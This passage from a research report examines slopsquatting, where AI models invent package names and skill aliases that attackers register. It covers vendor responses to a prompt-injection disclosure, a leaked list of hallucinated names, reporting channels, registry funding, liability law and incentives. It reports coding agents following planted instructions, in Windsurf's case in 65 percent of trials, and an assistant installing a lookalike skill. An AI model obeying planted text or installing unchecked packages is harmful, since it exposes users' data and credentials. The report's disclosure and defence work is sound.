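| Cursor | 23 March | No reward | Prompt injection is excluded, including asking the AI to clone an untrusted repository | Nobody |
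| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug | None; the product team will decide whether to fix it | Its own product team |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope | What a model is asked and answers is excluded, unless it verifiably harms the security of a covered service | Nobody |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope | A trusted user installed the skill, and nothing bypassed a security barrier | Nobody |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Closed | Hallucinations, other companies' products and dependency hijacking are excluded | A mailbox for model behaviour |
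| xAI | 7 May | Out of scope | Model issues are excluded | A safety mailbox |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Evaluating reserved aliases and other changes | Agrees there is a risk, but says its scans block malicious skills | Nobody |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability | The damage stays inside an isolated container | Nobody |

(Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it, in the hope that the model follows it as an instruction.)

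Seven of the ten rejected the report. Google, Cline and ClawHub left open the possibility of a change, but only ClawHub named specific ones. Besides reserving risky aliases, it was considering stronger checks on new names that resemble existing ones and requiring assistants to look up a skill before installing it.

When the researchers wrote the paper, they had not received a reply from the Anthropic mailbox to which they had been referred. On 19 May, they received what looks like a standard message from the xAI mailbox to which xAI's bug bounty program had just referred them. It said that a report about exploiting AI models was already being processed, and that other security reports should go to the bug bounty program.

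The researchers' own reporting was also incomplete. They write that they told the affected companies before publication, but their list of replies ends with a plan to inform others, including Windsurf and Copilot. Windsurf performed worst of the coding assistants they tested, carrying out the planted instructions in 65 percent of trials.

### Are the refusals reasonable?

Most of these answers came from bug bounty programs or applied similar rules. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, typically programming errors that let someone past a barrier. An engineer can reproduce such an error, repair it and close the report. Hallucinations fit this process badly because anyone can produce thousands of new ones by asking a model more questions, and a company that paid for each couldn't limit the bill.

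GitHub's argument is strong when applied to its website, because the attacker in this case only opens an account and creates a repository, as honest users do every day. Anthropic also has a point that most of the assistants were other companies' products. Those companies could make their assistants search before every fetch.

OpenClaw's argument is weaker. Its security policy trusts whatever a user chooses to install, but the user in these experiments asked for skill-vetter, and the assistant chose "vetter" instead. NanoClaw is right that a container protects the rest of the machine. But it also accepts in its reply that an attacker who gets in can copy all the data the agent can access, which could be a lot for a personal assistant.

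The answers are harder to defend when read together, because a fault that arises between several products can easily be out of scope for all of them. GitHub attributes the risk to models and agents, Anthropic to other companies' applications, and ClawHub partly to the assistant that guesses the name. OpenClaw, which provides both ClawHub and such an assistant, had closed the report ten days before ClawHub replied.

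A company that refuses to pay for a report may still fix the problem. Cursor rejected the report in March, but the April version of its command-line assistant searched before cloning far more often than the January version had. There is no evidence that the report prompted this change.

### Churilov's list

Churilov finished questioning the five models on 28 April 2026 and the next day sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security staff by email and to Socket through a ticket. Churilov planned to give them some time with the list before publishing anything.

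npm was harder to reach. Its security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders, and its support portal sent reports about the registry to a bug bounty program, which Churilov considered unsuited to academic research. Socket therefore reviewed the npm names, although it can't ban a name on npm.

PyPI replied with the number of names that outsiders could still register, but didn't say which ones. It may have been cautious because a list of open names is even more useful to an attacker than the full list, although Churilov already had the full list. Because PyPI hadn't identified the open names, Churilov couldn't work out how many of the remaining names were open after correcting the list in November, and had to ask PyPI again.

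The model developers came last, and in November Churilov still only planned to send each company the results for its own models. PyPI had heard about the shared names within a day of the last test, but the companies whose models generated them had apparently heard nothing directly from Churilov in six months.

### A blocklist is also a target list

Attackers can use a list of hallucinated package names as easily as a registry can. But once PyPI has banned a name, knowing it doesn't help an attacker on PyPI. A registry can therefore ban the names first and let others publish the list afterwards, as long as no other registry needs to act on the same names.

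This order doesn't work for phantom domains, because nobody can ban a domain name under every ending. Unit 42 has not published its list of roughly 250,000 unregistered domains. It also redacted part of each malicious domain name it reported, and offers the full names on request.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A small application maker can't block names from a list it can't see, and outsiders can't check the list for false positives. Churilov's earlier lists contained many packages that already existed. A determined attacker could still collect all the shared names again for about $11, so secrecy mainly deters people who would register names from a ready-made list but wouldn't bother to make one.

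The current version of Churilov's paper prints no hallucinated name that an outsider could register, because its examples all come from npm scopes that already have owners. Verified researchers can ask for the models' full answers. Earlier versions printed 18 names from the list, 13 of which are still on it.

### Six months in public by mistake

On 30 April, one day after the disclosure, Churilov accidentally included the full list in the study's public code repository. An open research archive stored a copy, which got 20 downloads.

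Churilov noticed on 23 July and told Socket, but didn't remove the list from the current version of the repository until August. Someone had already made a public fork on 26 July, which still contains the list. Anyone could still find the list in the repository's history and in the archive until 7 November, when Churilov removed it from both and told PyPI. By then, PyPI had held the list for six months without being told that attackers could read it too.

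The accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing hallucinated names leads people to register them. Churilov wrote down the plan before checking the registries, which makes it harder to pick a convenient comparison afterwards, though the only proof of the timing is Churilov's own record. The main comparison was with the 128 names that exactly four of the five models invented, none of which had been published. Churilov sorted both groups by how often the models gave each name and by the name's length, and kept only the categories that contained names from both groups.

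| People registered, by 7 November | Published names | Unpublished names |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 |
| All hallucinated names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

There is no sign that publication attracted squatters. Someone registered only one of the published names, 47 days after it appeared in the second version of the paper, and that package was empty.

But the study could have detected only a very large effect, because registrations are rare. At a rate of 1 percent, about one of the 104 published names would be registered anyway. If publication had tripled that rate, the expected number would be three, and a difference of two could easily be due to chance. Churilov calculates that the rate would have needed to reach about 10.5 percent, or 11 of the 104 names, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

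In the main comparison, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of publication runs from a 6.9 percentage point decrease in the registration rate to a 2.5 point increase. When published names are compared with all the unpublished names, the upper end is 4.2 points, so the data are consistent with published names being registered at almost five times the rate of unpublished ones.

The registries' existing rules also made some of the published names impossible to register. If PyPI banned more of them after the disclosure in April, that alone could explain the zero. Churilov doesn't say whether it did, and no registry has reviewed the unpublished names in the same way.

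The list was also almost unknown. It was in a folder of a research repository, and its 20 downloads may have included no attackers. The result is reassuring about a brief leak of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about a well-known blocklist that a registry updated every week, which attackers would have good reason to follow.

### What the existing channels carry

Several channels already carry information about malicious packages, dangerous websites or faulty models, but none was designed for names that a model invents and nobody has registered yet.

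The OSV database collects security problems in open-source software, including the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) records of malicious packages. Churilov used these records to find the names of removed malware that models still suggest. The database is public, so a model developer could run the same check on its own model's answers. But a record exists only after someone has published a package and someone else has found it to be malicious, so OSV can't be used to flag unclaimed names.

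The Cyber Threat Alliance is an association of security companies that exchange information about attacks. Unit 42's parent company shared its findings on phantom domains with the other members, who can use them to protect their customers. Sharing this way is quick and avoids publishing a list of targets, but it doesn't help people whose security products come from companies outside the alliance. Unit 42 doesn't mention telling the developers of the two models it tested.

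*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, including the forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, several incident databases, and organizations that coordinate responses to software flaws. AI incident databases mostly collect reports of harm that has already happened, but some, such as the AI Incident Database, also take reports of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. A recurring hallucinated name would qualify. Publishing it there would inform researchers, but the database's operators can't ban the name or retrain the model, and the entry might prompt a squatter to register the name.

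The survey found that the forms have little in common. OpenAI's bug bounty form has 7 fields and the one from MITRE, a US research organization, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same fault.

### One report for everyone

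Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after this survey to solve that problem. It began with a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, where participants asked for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and others developed the proposal further in 2025, and that summer the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations about a working version.

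Churilov's list could have gone through it as follows:

1. Churilov answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next.
2. Churilov fills in at least six required fields, and up to 30 in all. They can identify the exact models affected, which developers need in order to reproduce a fault.
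3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report that other software can read. By default it keeps no copy on its server, because a central store of unfixed flaws would tempt attackers.
4. It suggests recipients based on the models named, in this case Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek if all four take part, along with coordinators and databases. Churilov decides who gets the report.

The fourth step mostly didn't work yet when the team released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. The system was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers had tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but nobody had measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

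One of its connections is to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has long handled software flaws that affect many companies at once. Its staff can review a report, contact all the affected companies and issue a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw. This would suit failures that several models share, but a hallucinated name may not get a number. OpenClaw replied to Spira and colleagues that attacks relying only on prompt injection don't qualify unless they also get past a security barrier.

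A bill in the US Congress, the U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would create a similar system with government support. Three representatives from both parties introduced it on 18 June. Under a replacement text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a national database of AI flaws and help develop rules for reporting them, including when to make them public. The replacement text's definition of a flaw closely follows the one in *FLARE-AI* and adds that a flaw need not involve "malicious intent or related harm". A name that a model keeps inventing should therefore count as a flaw even before an attacker registers it.

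Reporting would be voluntary, and NIST would have to report to Congress on the program within three years. Deborah Ross's office describes the program in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* as a way for AI developers to disclose flaws in their own models, although the replacement text also covers reports from universities, companies and public bodies. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September but none had reached the floor, so the flaw-reporting bill had not yet passed the House.

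The US government already runs a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, directed the Treasury to form it with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was working by the following month, and providers of open-source software take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It uses AI to find faults in software and coordinates the patches. A hallucinated package name isn't a fault in code, so there is nothing to patch, but the participants could presumably use the same contacts to share lists of hallucinated names.

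### Routes that are still missing

When GitHub finds a leaked key, it can notify the company that issued the key. Package registries have no similar arrangement for telling model developers about hallucinated package names, even though the registries' logs of failed installs may be the best evidence of which mistakes reach real users.

Suppose npm logs thousands of failed requests in a week for a package that has never existed. npm could send the name to the large model developers, and each could prompt its own model with questions that might produce the name. A developer whose model produces it could filter it out of install commands within days and later train the model to stop producing it.

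A leaked key often shows who issued it, but a failed request for a package doesn't show which model, if any, suggested the name. npm would have to ask several model developers to check whether their models suggest it. To avoid revealing the names of companies' private packages, npm could send only names that also come up when it prompts a few models itself, or that people request from many unrelated networks.

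Model developers could also send information to the package registries. A developer that runs its own model can see which package names the model gives in real conversations, and could look up a sample of them in the registries. The unregistered names that come up most often would make a better blocklist than any researcher's, because they reflect what people really ask. The developer could send PyPI the names without the conversations. No large model developer has publicly described doing this.

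FLARE-AI doesn't yet fill either gap. Its team consulted AI developers, incident databases, universities and bug bounty companies, but it lists no package registry or skill marketplace among them. If Churilov had used the system, the report might have reached all four model developers, but Churilov would still have had to email PyPI separately.

People who run downloaded models are even harder to reach, because the developer usually doesn't know who they are. Hugging Face, a site where many of them get their models, helped develop FLARE-AI. The site could show a warning on a model's page when someone reports names that the model keeps inventing, but people who had already downloaded the model would see it only if they went back to the page.

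## Who pays, and who is liable

PyPI charges nothing to publish or install a package, so donations pay for the staff who remove malware and ban package names that AI models hallucinate. Some donors are companies that develop those models. Victims of a malicious package may have a legal claim against the application maker or the model developer, but EU law excludes many of the losses these packages cause.

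### PyPI's staff and running costs

In November 2026 the non-profit Python Software Foundation hired another security specialist, Brett Smith. He works with Mike Fiedler, until then the only full-time safety employee at PyPI, Python's package registry, and with Seth Larson, who mostly handles the security of Python itself. According to the foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026), Smith will both fix flaws in Python and remove malware from PyPI, so PyPI gets only part of his time. The amount of malware that staff removed from PyPI had grown by 60 percent in a year.

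Software now does much of the urgent work. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026) record about 306 malware reports in May. PyPI automatically quarantined 173 of the 233 reported packages, usually as soon as a report arrived, though about 80 reports were still waiting for human review at the end of the month because Fiedler had spent much of it at conferences. None of the 209 reports from trusted reporters was wrong.

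Half of the packages were online for about 1.3 hours or less before PyPI acted, but one in ten was online for about 66 hours or longer. PyPI could well be slow to act on a squatter's little-used package.

Delivering the packages probably costs far more than policing them. Fastly, a company that speeds up websites by serving copies from many locations, gives the Python Software Foundation services worth about $4.5 million a year, and the Foundation has little money to replace them. In August 2025 it paused its grants to Python groups and expected its main conference, which used to make a surplus, to lose money (Python Software Foundation, 2025). During the 2026 conference the Foundation's director of engineering was the only person on call and sometimes had to deal with PyPI problems at night.

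npm doesn't depend on donations in the same way, because GitHub runs it and Microsoft owns GitHub. Neither company publishes npm's budget or the size of its security team, so outsiders can't tell whether npm spends more on safety than PyPI does.

Many other registries are in PyPI's position. In the joint letter *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (OpenSSF, 2026), registry operators say their services run on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers. They expect the world's registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, at a cost of millions of dollars, and say that AI coding agents are adding to the load. They want companies that use the registries commercially to become paying customers. Many of the same operators had already called for this in *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025).

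Some registries have begun to look for funding. Packagist, the PHP registry, has started a sponsorship programme, and a working group that the Rust Foundation helped to form is developing ways for registries to fund themselves. In June the Python Software Foundation was hiring an engineer to bring in revenue from PyPI, the Python registry.

### What AI companies have given

Anthropic has promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, which pays for Smith's job. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* describes plans for tools that would check every package uploaded to PyPI, instead of waiting for reports, and for a collection of known malware to help design them. The Foundation will also use the money for general work, including community grants and running PyPI.

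The Foundation had recently refused a US government grant of the same amount, according to Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Receives $1.5 Million From Anthropic*. The grant was for similar security work, and its terms would have restricted the Foundation's diversity programmes. Without Anthropic's money, the automatic checks might have had no funding.

The AI companies' largest joint gift went to open-source software in general. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money. Alpha-Omega also funds Larson's and Fiedler's jobs, so some of the new money may reach PyPI indirectly.

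| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly | About $4.5 million a year, in services | Delivering web content and packages |
| Anthropic | $1.5 million over two years | Python security and the Foundation's general work |
| Seven companies, through the Linux Foundation | $12.5 million in total | Security of open-source software in general |
| The Foundation's 2026 public fundraiser | $167,000 (goal) | General work |

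Anthropic's gift is $750,000 a year, over four times the goal of the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Fundraiser campaign for 2026* but a sixth of what Fastly's services are worth. It is large enough to change what the security team can do, but it would not cover PyPI's running costs.

### Is any payment tied to the models' mistakes?

None of these donors has publicly linked its gift to hallucinated names, or based the amount on how often its models invent them. The joint gift responds to a different problem that AI creates. AI tools now find more possible flaws in open-source software than its programmers can deal with, and AWS gives this as the reason for the investment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux programmer, welcomed the help but warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem.

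The gifts do not match the error rates either. In Churilov's test, Anthropic's two models had the lowest rates of hallucinated packages, yet Anthropic made the direct gift to PyPI's owner. DeepSeek's model had a higher rate, and DeepSeek is not among the donors to the joint fund. This comparison does not account for how many people use each model to write code, which matters at least as much as the rate.

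Package registries would struggle to charge developers for their models' mistakes, because a registry's log of failed requests doesn't identify the model. Registries could base a fee on each model's error rate in a standard test, multiplied by the amount of code it writes, but developers would have to disclose that amount. The paid services that registries are now considering would more likely charge for heavy use, so a company whose agents download millions of correct packages would pay more than one whose agents request a few thousand that don't exist.

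Repeating Churilov's $1,160 test every month to predict hallucinated names would cost $13,920 a year in model queries, just under 2 percent of Anthropic's annual gift. Checking the results by hand would cost more, and PyPI lacks staff time. An AI developer could help a good deal by lending an employee to do the checking, or by paying the Foundation to hire one.

Donors may also prefer to fund features they need themselves. The June minutes record talks with Nvidia, which was potentially willing to pay for engineering work on PyPI, including a feature that reserves names for an organization. Nvidia would benefit directly from that feature, but no company has the same reason to pay for protecting made-up package names that don't contain its own name.

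### Costs that appear in no budget

Volunteer administrators review malware reports and appeals over names, and nobody publishes how many hours they spend. Independent researchers also spend their own time and sometimes their own money, as Churilov did. Security companies send PyPI many of the malware reports for free, although the publicity helps them sell their products.

Programmers rename projects that PyPI refuses, brands buy domains they don't need, and companies pay for filters and scanners partly to guard against other companies' models. A list of banned names can reduce spending on filters and scanners only a little, because companies need most of the same products to protect against ordinary malware and phishing.

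The victims' losses are the hardest to estimate. No reliable total exists for attacks that used hallucinated package names, partly because a victim who finds malware may never learn that a model suggested the package. Even when the attacker steals no money, a programmer whose machine ran a malicious package has to replace every password and key the package could read, and check whether anyone has used them.

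### Software as a product in the EU

Courts can move some of these losses to the companies that made the software. The main new instrument is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. Its rules are for "no-fault" liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The victim has to prove three things:

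- The product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.
- The victim suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers.
- The defect caused the damage.

The directive applies to products first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't make clear whether software counts as a product. All five models in Churilov's test are older, so a victim could claim under the new rules only if the developer had since substantially modified the product.

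Software now clearly counts as a product, including AI systems that run on the manufacturer's own servers. A coding assistant would be a product, and the model inside it probably a component. If the application maker and the model developer were both liable, the victim could claim the full amount from either. Neither can avoid liability through its terms of use, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not make an unsafe product safe.

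Article 13 does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a product defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. In the preamble, the European Union gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness, which fits an attacker who registers a hallucinated package name well. Because the rule also covers omissions, a model developer could not reduce the compensation by arguing that PyPI should have removed the package sooner.

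A court may reduce the compensation if the victims were themselves at fault. This could apply to a user who approved an assistant's request to install a package despite a clear warning. The approval should count less against the user if the request gave as little information as the `npx` prompt does.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence would be weak here because researchers were already publishing tests of hallucinated package names in 2024.

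A better defence is that the model only supplied wrong information. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *VI v KRONE*, a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare a wrong package name in a chatbot's answer to the wrong word in that newspaper. The comparison is less convincing when an agent runs the install command itself, because the software's own action then causes the damage and the user may never read the name.

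The directive's biggest limits are on who can claim and for which losses. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but it excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses or data leaks on their own. Malicious packages often steal passwords and keys from programmers at work, so the directive doesn't cover much of the typical damage from slopsquatting.

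Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its makers develop and supply it non-commercially. Under the preamble, offering such software on an open repository does not normally count as putting it on the market. This protects PyPI and the volunteers who publish there, but it may not protect a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, since a free product can still be part of a business.

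### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Authorities enforce it with fines, whereas the Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation. The act would normally cover a coding assistant that people install on their computers, along with any remote service that its manufacturer designed and that it needs to work. It may not cover a chatbot that exists only as a website.

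Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If an assistant regularly installs a package under a hallucinated name, that flaw seems to meet the definition once an attacker has registered the name, but the text is not conclusive. A company that excludes hallucinations from its bug bounty program might therefore still have to report one to the authorities.

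As adopted, the act's other main duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take care that components from other sources, including free ones, don't make their products insecure. A company that lets an agent choose packages for its product will be responsible for checking them.

The act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organizations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The Python Software Foundation probably qualifies for its work on the Python language. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but they do not face the act's fines. A registry doesn't take on a manufacturer's responsibility for packages merely by hosting them on an open repository.

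### The position of hosts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host, such as a package registry or code host, isn't liable for illegal material that other people upload unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Authorities can't require a host to monitor everything it stores, and a host doesn't lose its protection by voluntarily searching for illegal material.

For slopsquatting, this means PyPI should act promptly on a credible malware report. PyPI could ignore a list of predicted names without losing the exemption, because there is no illegal material to remove while the names are unregistered. It would still have to act on a later report about a package under one of those names.

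In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives hosts broader protection. Courts generally may not treat an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, even if the service knew about it. So a victim would have difficulty suing npm merely for hosting an attacker's package. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecution, and it doesn't protect attackers from liability for their own code.

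The same law helps companies that block too much. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a US appeals court protected Kaspersky, a security company, from a lawsuit by Zango, whose software Kaspersky's filter had blocked. Ten years later, in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, the court ruled that this protection does not cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons. A filter maker that blocks a harmless new domain by mistake is thus fairly safe from a lawsuit, and the domain's owner usually bears the loss.

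Model developers have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection, because a hallucinated name comes from their own model. But a US victim would still face obstacles under product liability law, which is mostly state law and generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. Courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the Character.AI chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a slopsquatting victim would do better to argue that the agent installs packages without checking them than that the model gave a wrong answer.

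### One bad install, two victims

Suppose a private user in the EU asks an agent to build a family photo album, and the agent was launched after the new rules began. The model invents a package name that an attacker has registered, and the agent installs the package without asking. Malware in the package destroys the user's photos and steals a bank password, which the attacker uses to take €3,000.

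The user could claim the photo recovery costs from the application maker, and possibly from the model developer. If the photos could be restored from a backup for free, the user may have no financial loss to claim. The court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the case is still too technical for the user to prove fully, the court can presume the defect or its connection to the damage once the user shows that it is likely.

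The stolen €3,000 is a purely financial loss, so the directive doesn't cover it. EU payment rules generally require the bank to refund a payment its customer didn't authorize, with exceptions such as gross negligence. The bank would then bear the loss, although it built neither the model nor the agent.

Suppose the same package reaches a small software company, and the attacker uses the company's cloud account to run up a bill of €200,000 and copy its customers' data. The company cannot claim under the directive. It could sue the application maker under their contract, but such contracts usually limit how much it can recover. National law may allow a claim for negligence, though some countries make it hard to recover purely financial losses this way.

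| Claim against | Private user | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes, if anyone can find the attacker | Yes, if anyone can find the attacker |
| Application maker | Yes, for the photos | Possibly, under the contract or for negligence |
| Model developer | Possibly, for the photos | Possibly, for negligence or under a contract |
| Package registry | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, unless it ignored a report |

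The company may also have to pay others, and the people who can claim from it could easily outnumber those it can claim from. Its customers could claim compensation under EU data protection law if poor security exposed their personal data. If it had shipped the malicious package inside its own product, it would be that product's manufacturer, and private users could claim from it under the directive.

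A freelance programmer falls between these two cases. Freelancers are natural persons, but the directive excludes the work files that an attacker is most likely to damage. They could claim for private photos but not for a client's project on the same laptop.

### Making the cheapest preventer pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued for reducing the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. When several people could have prevented an accident, the law can do this by placing the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

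The comparison comes down to a sum:

total cost = cost of prevention + harm that remains

Suppose, using invented figures, that squatters would cause $1 million of harm a year through the shared names and another $1 million through the many rarer ones. PyPI and npm could ban the shared names for $20,000 and prevent 80 percent of the harm from those names. Five developers could fix their models for $100,000 each and prevent 90 percent of all the harm. Users could check every install, which would take $2 million worth of their time and prevent half of all the harm.

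| Who acts | Total, shared names only | Total, all names |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Users | $2,500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Registries | $220,000 | $1,220,000 |
| Model developers | $600,000 | $700,000 |

Registries can prevent the harm from shared names most cheaply by far. Once the long tail is included, developers can prevent harm most cheaply, because a ban list does nothing about names that aren't on it. Having both act would cost slightly less still. If the ban also stopped 80 percent of the shared-name harm that the developers' fixes had missed, the total would be $640,000. Nobody has measured the real figures, and modest changes to these ones could alter the ranking.

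The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply also may not be the one with the money. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) suggests that when it is unclear who that party is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily pay the right party to prevent the harm. Model developers fit that description fairly well because they are few compared with users, the larger ones have plenty of money, and they already give to the registries. A developer liable for its users' losses could pay PyPI to ban names if that cost less than retraining the model.

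### Should a registry be liable as a gatekeeper?

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) concerns people who can stop wrongdoing by refusing to help, such as an accountant who won't approve a fraudulent company's accounts. Kraakman set four conditions for making them liable. Package registries meet some of these conditions better than others:

1. **Punishing the wrongdoers directly doesn't work well enough.** This is largely true of squatters, who can use throwaway accounts and live in another country.
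2. **The gatekeepers lack enough reason to act on their own.** PyPI's staff already work hard to remove malware, and their main shortage is of money and time.
3. **They can stop the wrongdoing reliably.** A ban stops one name on one registry, but an attacker can choose another name or wait for a model to invent a web domain.
4. **The law can get them to do it at a reasonable cost.** Banning a short list is cheap. Inspecting nearly 900 new packages a day by hand would not be.

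Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006) that internet providers should bear some liability for malicious code that their customers spread. The attackers are often impossible to find or too poor to pay, while the provider can notice suspicious traffic and cut it off. A provider with complete immunity would tend to do too little, since other people suffer most of the harm.

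The argument applies to a registry in one respect, because npm, unlike the victims, can see repeated requests for a missing name and refuse to register it. But PyPI is free to use, so it can't add the cost of security to its users' bills as an internet provider can.

Liability could ruin such a registry. If PyPI had owed $100 for each of the 119,000 downloads of the malicious litellm versions, the total would have been $11.9 million, nearly eight times Anthropic's gift. Many of those downloads may have been automated and harmed nobody, but defending against the claims would still have been expensive.

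A liable registry would also have good reason to reject too many packages. It would pay for every malicious package that got through and earn nothing from a useful one, so it might reject unknown authors or hold their work for weeks. Lichtman and Posner recognized that internet providers might similarly drop customers who seemed risky. They answered that immunity has the opposite problem and that lawmakers could adjust the rules to limit the damage. That answer is less persuasive for a registry run by a charity, because somebody would have to fund the most obvious adjustment, a subsidy.

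Calabresi's approach may also seem unfair, because it places costs where they do the most good, whether or not the party bearing them caused the problem. Many people would object to fining PyPI for a package name that a company's model invented. Users could also object if the law required them to check every package, when they had bought an agent to avoid that work.

Application makers should probably be the ones liable to users. They can make an agent search before it installs anything, they have a contract with the customer, and many of them charge for the product. They can also bargain with model developers over who pays for a faulty model, although a small application maker will have little leverage over a large developer. Registries could keep their exemption as long as they act on reports, and more of their funding could come from the companies whose agents use them.

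The EU's rules are already close to this arrangement for private users, since they make manufacturers liable but not non-commercial registries. The gap is larger for professional programmers and companies, who have to rely on contracts that the application maker usually wrote.

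## Whether outside defences weaken the motive to fix the model

When a registry blocks the names a model invents, the model does less damage, and its developer has less to gain from fixing it. This is a form of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. For example, someone whose bicycle is fully insured may buy a cheaper lock. A registry prevents losses instead of paying for them, but it can affect the developer in the same way.

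### The argument in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model's hallucinated names would cause 100 units of harm a year if nobody did anything about them. A fix costs the developer 12 and cuts the harm to 40. The developer bears 30 percent of whatever harm remains, through lost customers and compensation, and other people bear the rest. Then a registry starts blocking half of the harm, whether or not the developer has fixed the model. The developer's costs are:

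| | No registry defence | Registry blocks half |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes the model | 12 + 30% of 40 = 24 | 12 + 30% of 20 = 18 |
| Developer does nothing | 30% of 100 = 30 | 30% of 50 = 15 |

The developer saves 6 by fixing the model when there is no registry, but saves 3 by doing nothing when there is one. The remaining harm then rises from 40 to 50, so the registry leaves people worse off.

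This reversal happens only when the developer bears between 20 and 40 percent of the harm. Without the registry, the fix prevents 60 units of harm, which is worth more than 12 to the developer only if its share exceeds 20 percent. With the registry, the fix prevents only 30 units, so the share has to exceed 40 percent. Below 20 percent the developer never fixes the model and above 40 percent it always does, so in both ranges the registry halves the harm.

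The real share may well be below that range. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Slopsquatting fits that description, since a victim may never learn that a model suggested the package. If a developer bears only 5 percent of the harm, it has little motive to fix the model even without the registry's defences, so those defences can hardly weaken that motive.

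The effect also depends on how much of the harm the registry blocks. At a share of 30 percent, the developer keeps fixing the model as long as the registry blocks less than a third of the harm. Above a third, the developer stops, but once the registry blocks more than 60 percent, fewer than 40 units of harm remain. People are therefore worse off only when the registry blocks between a third and 60 percent of the harm.

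The fix alone costs society 52, which is 12 for the fix itself plus 40 for the harm that remains. Blocking alone costs 50 plus whatever the registry spends, and doing both costs 32 plus the same amount. Doing both is therefore best if the registry spends less than 20 on blocking. If it spends 10, the total is 42 with both defences and 60 with blocking alone. This is a good reason to give the developer an incentive to continue fixing the model, but it does little to justify telling the registry to stop blocking.

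### When one party's care replaces another's

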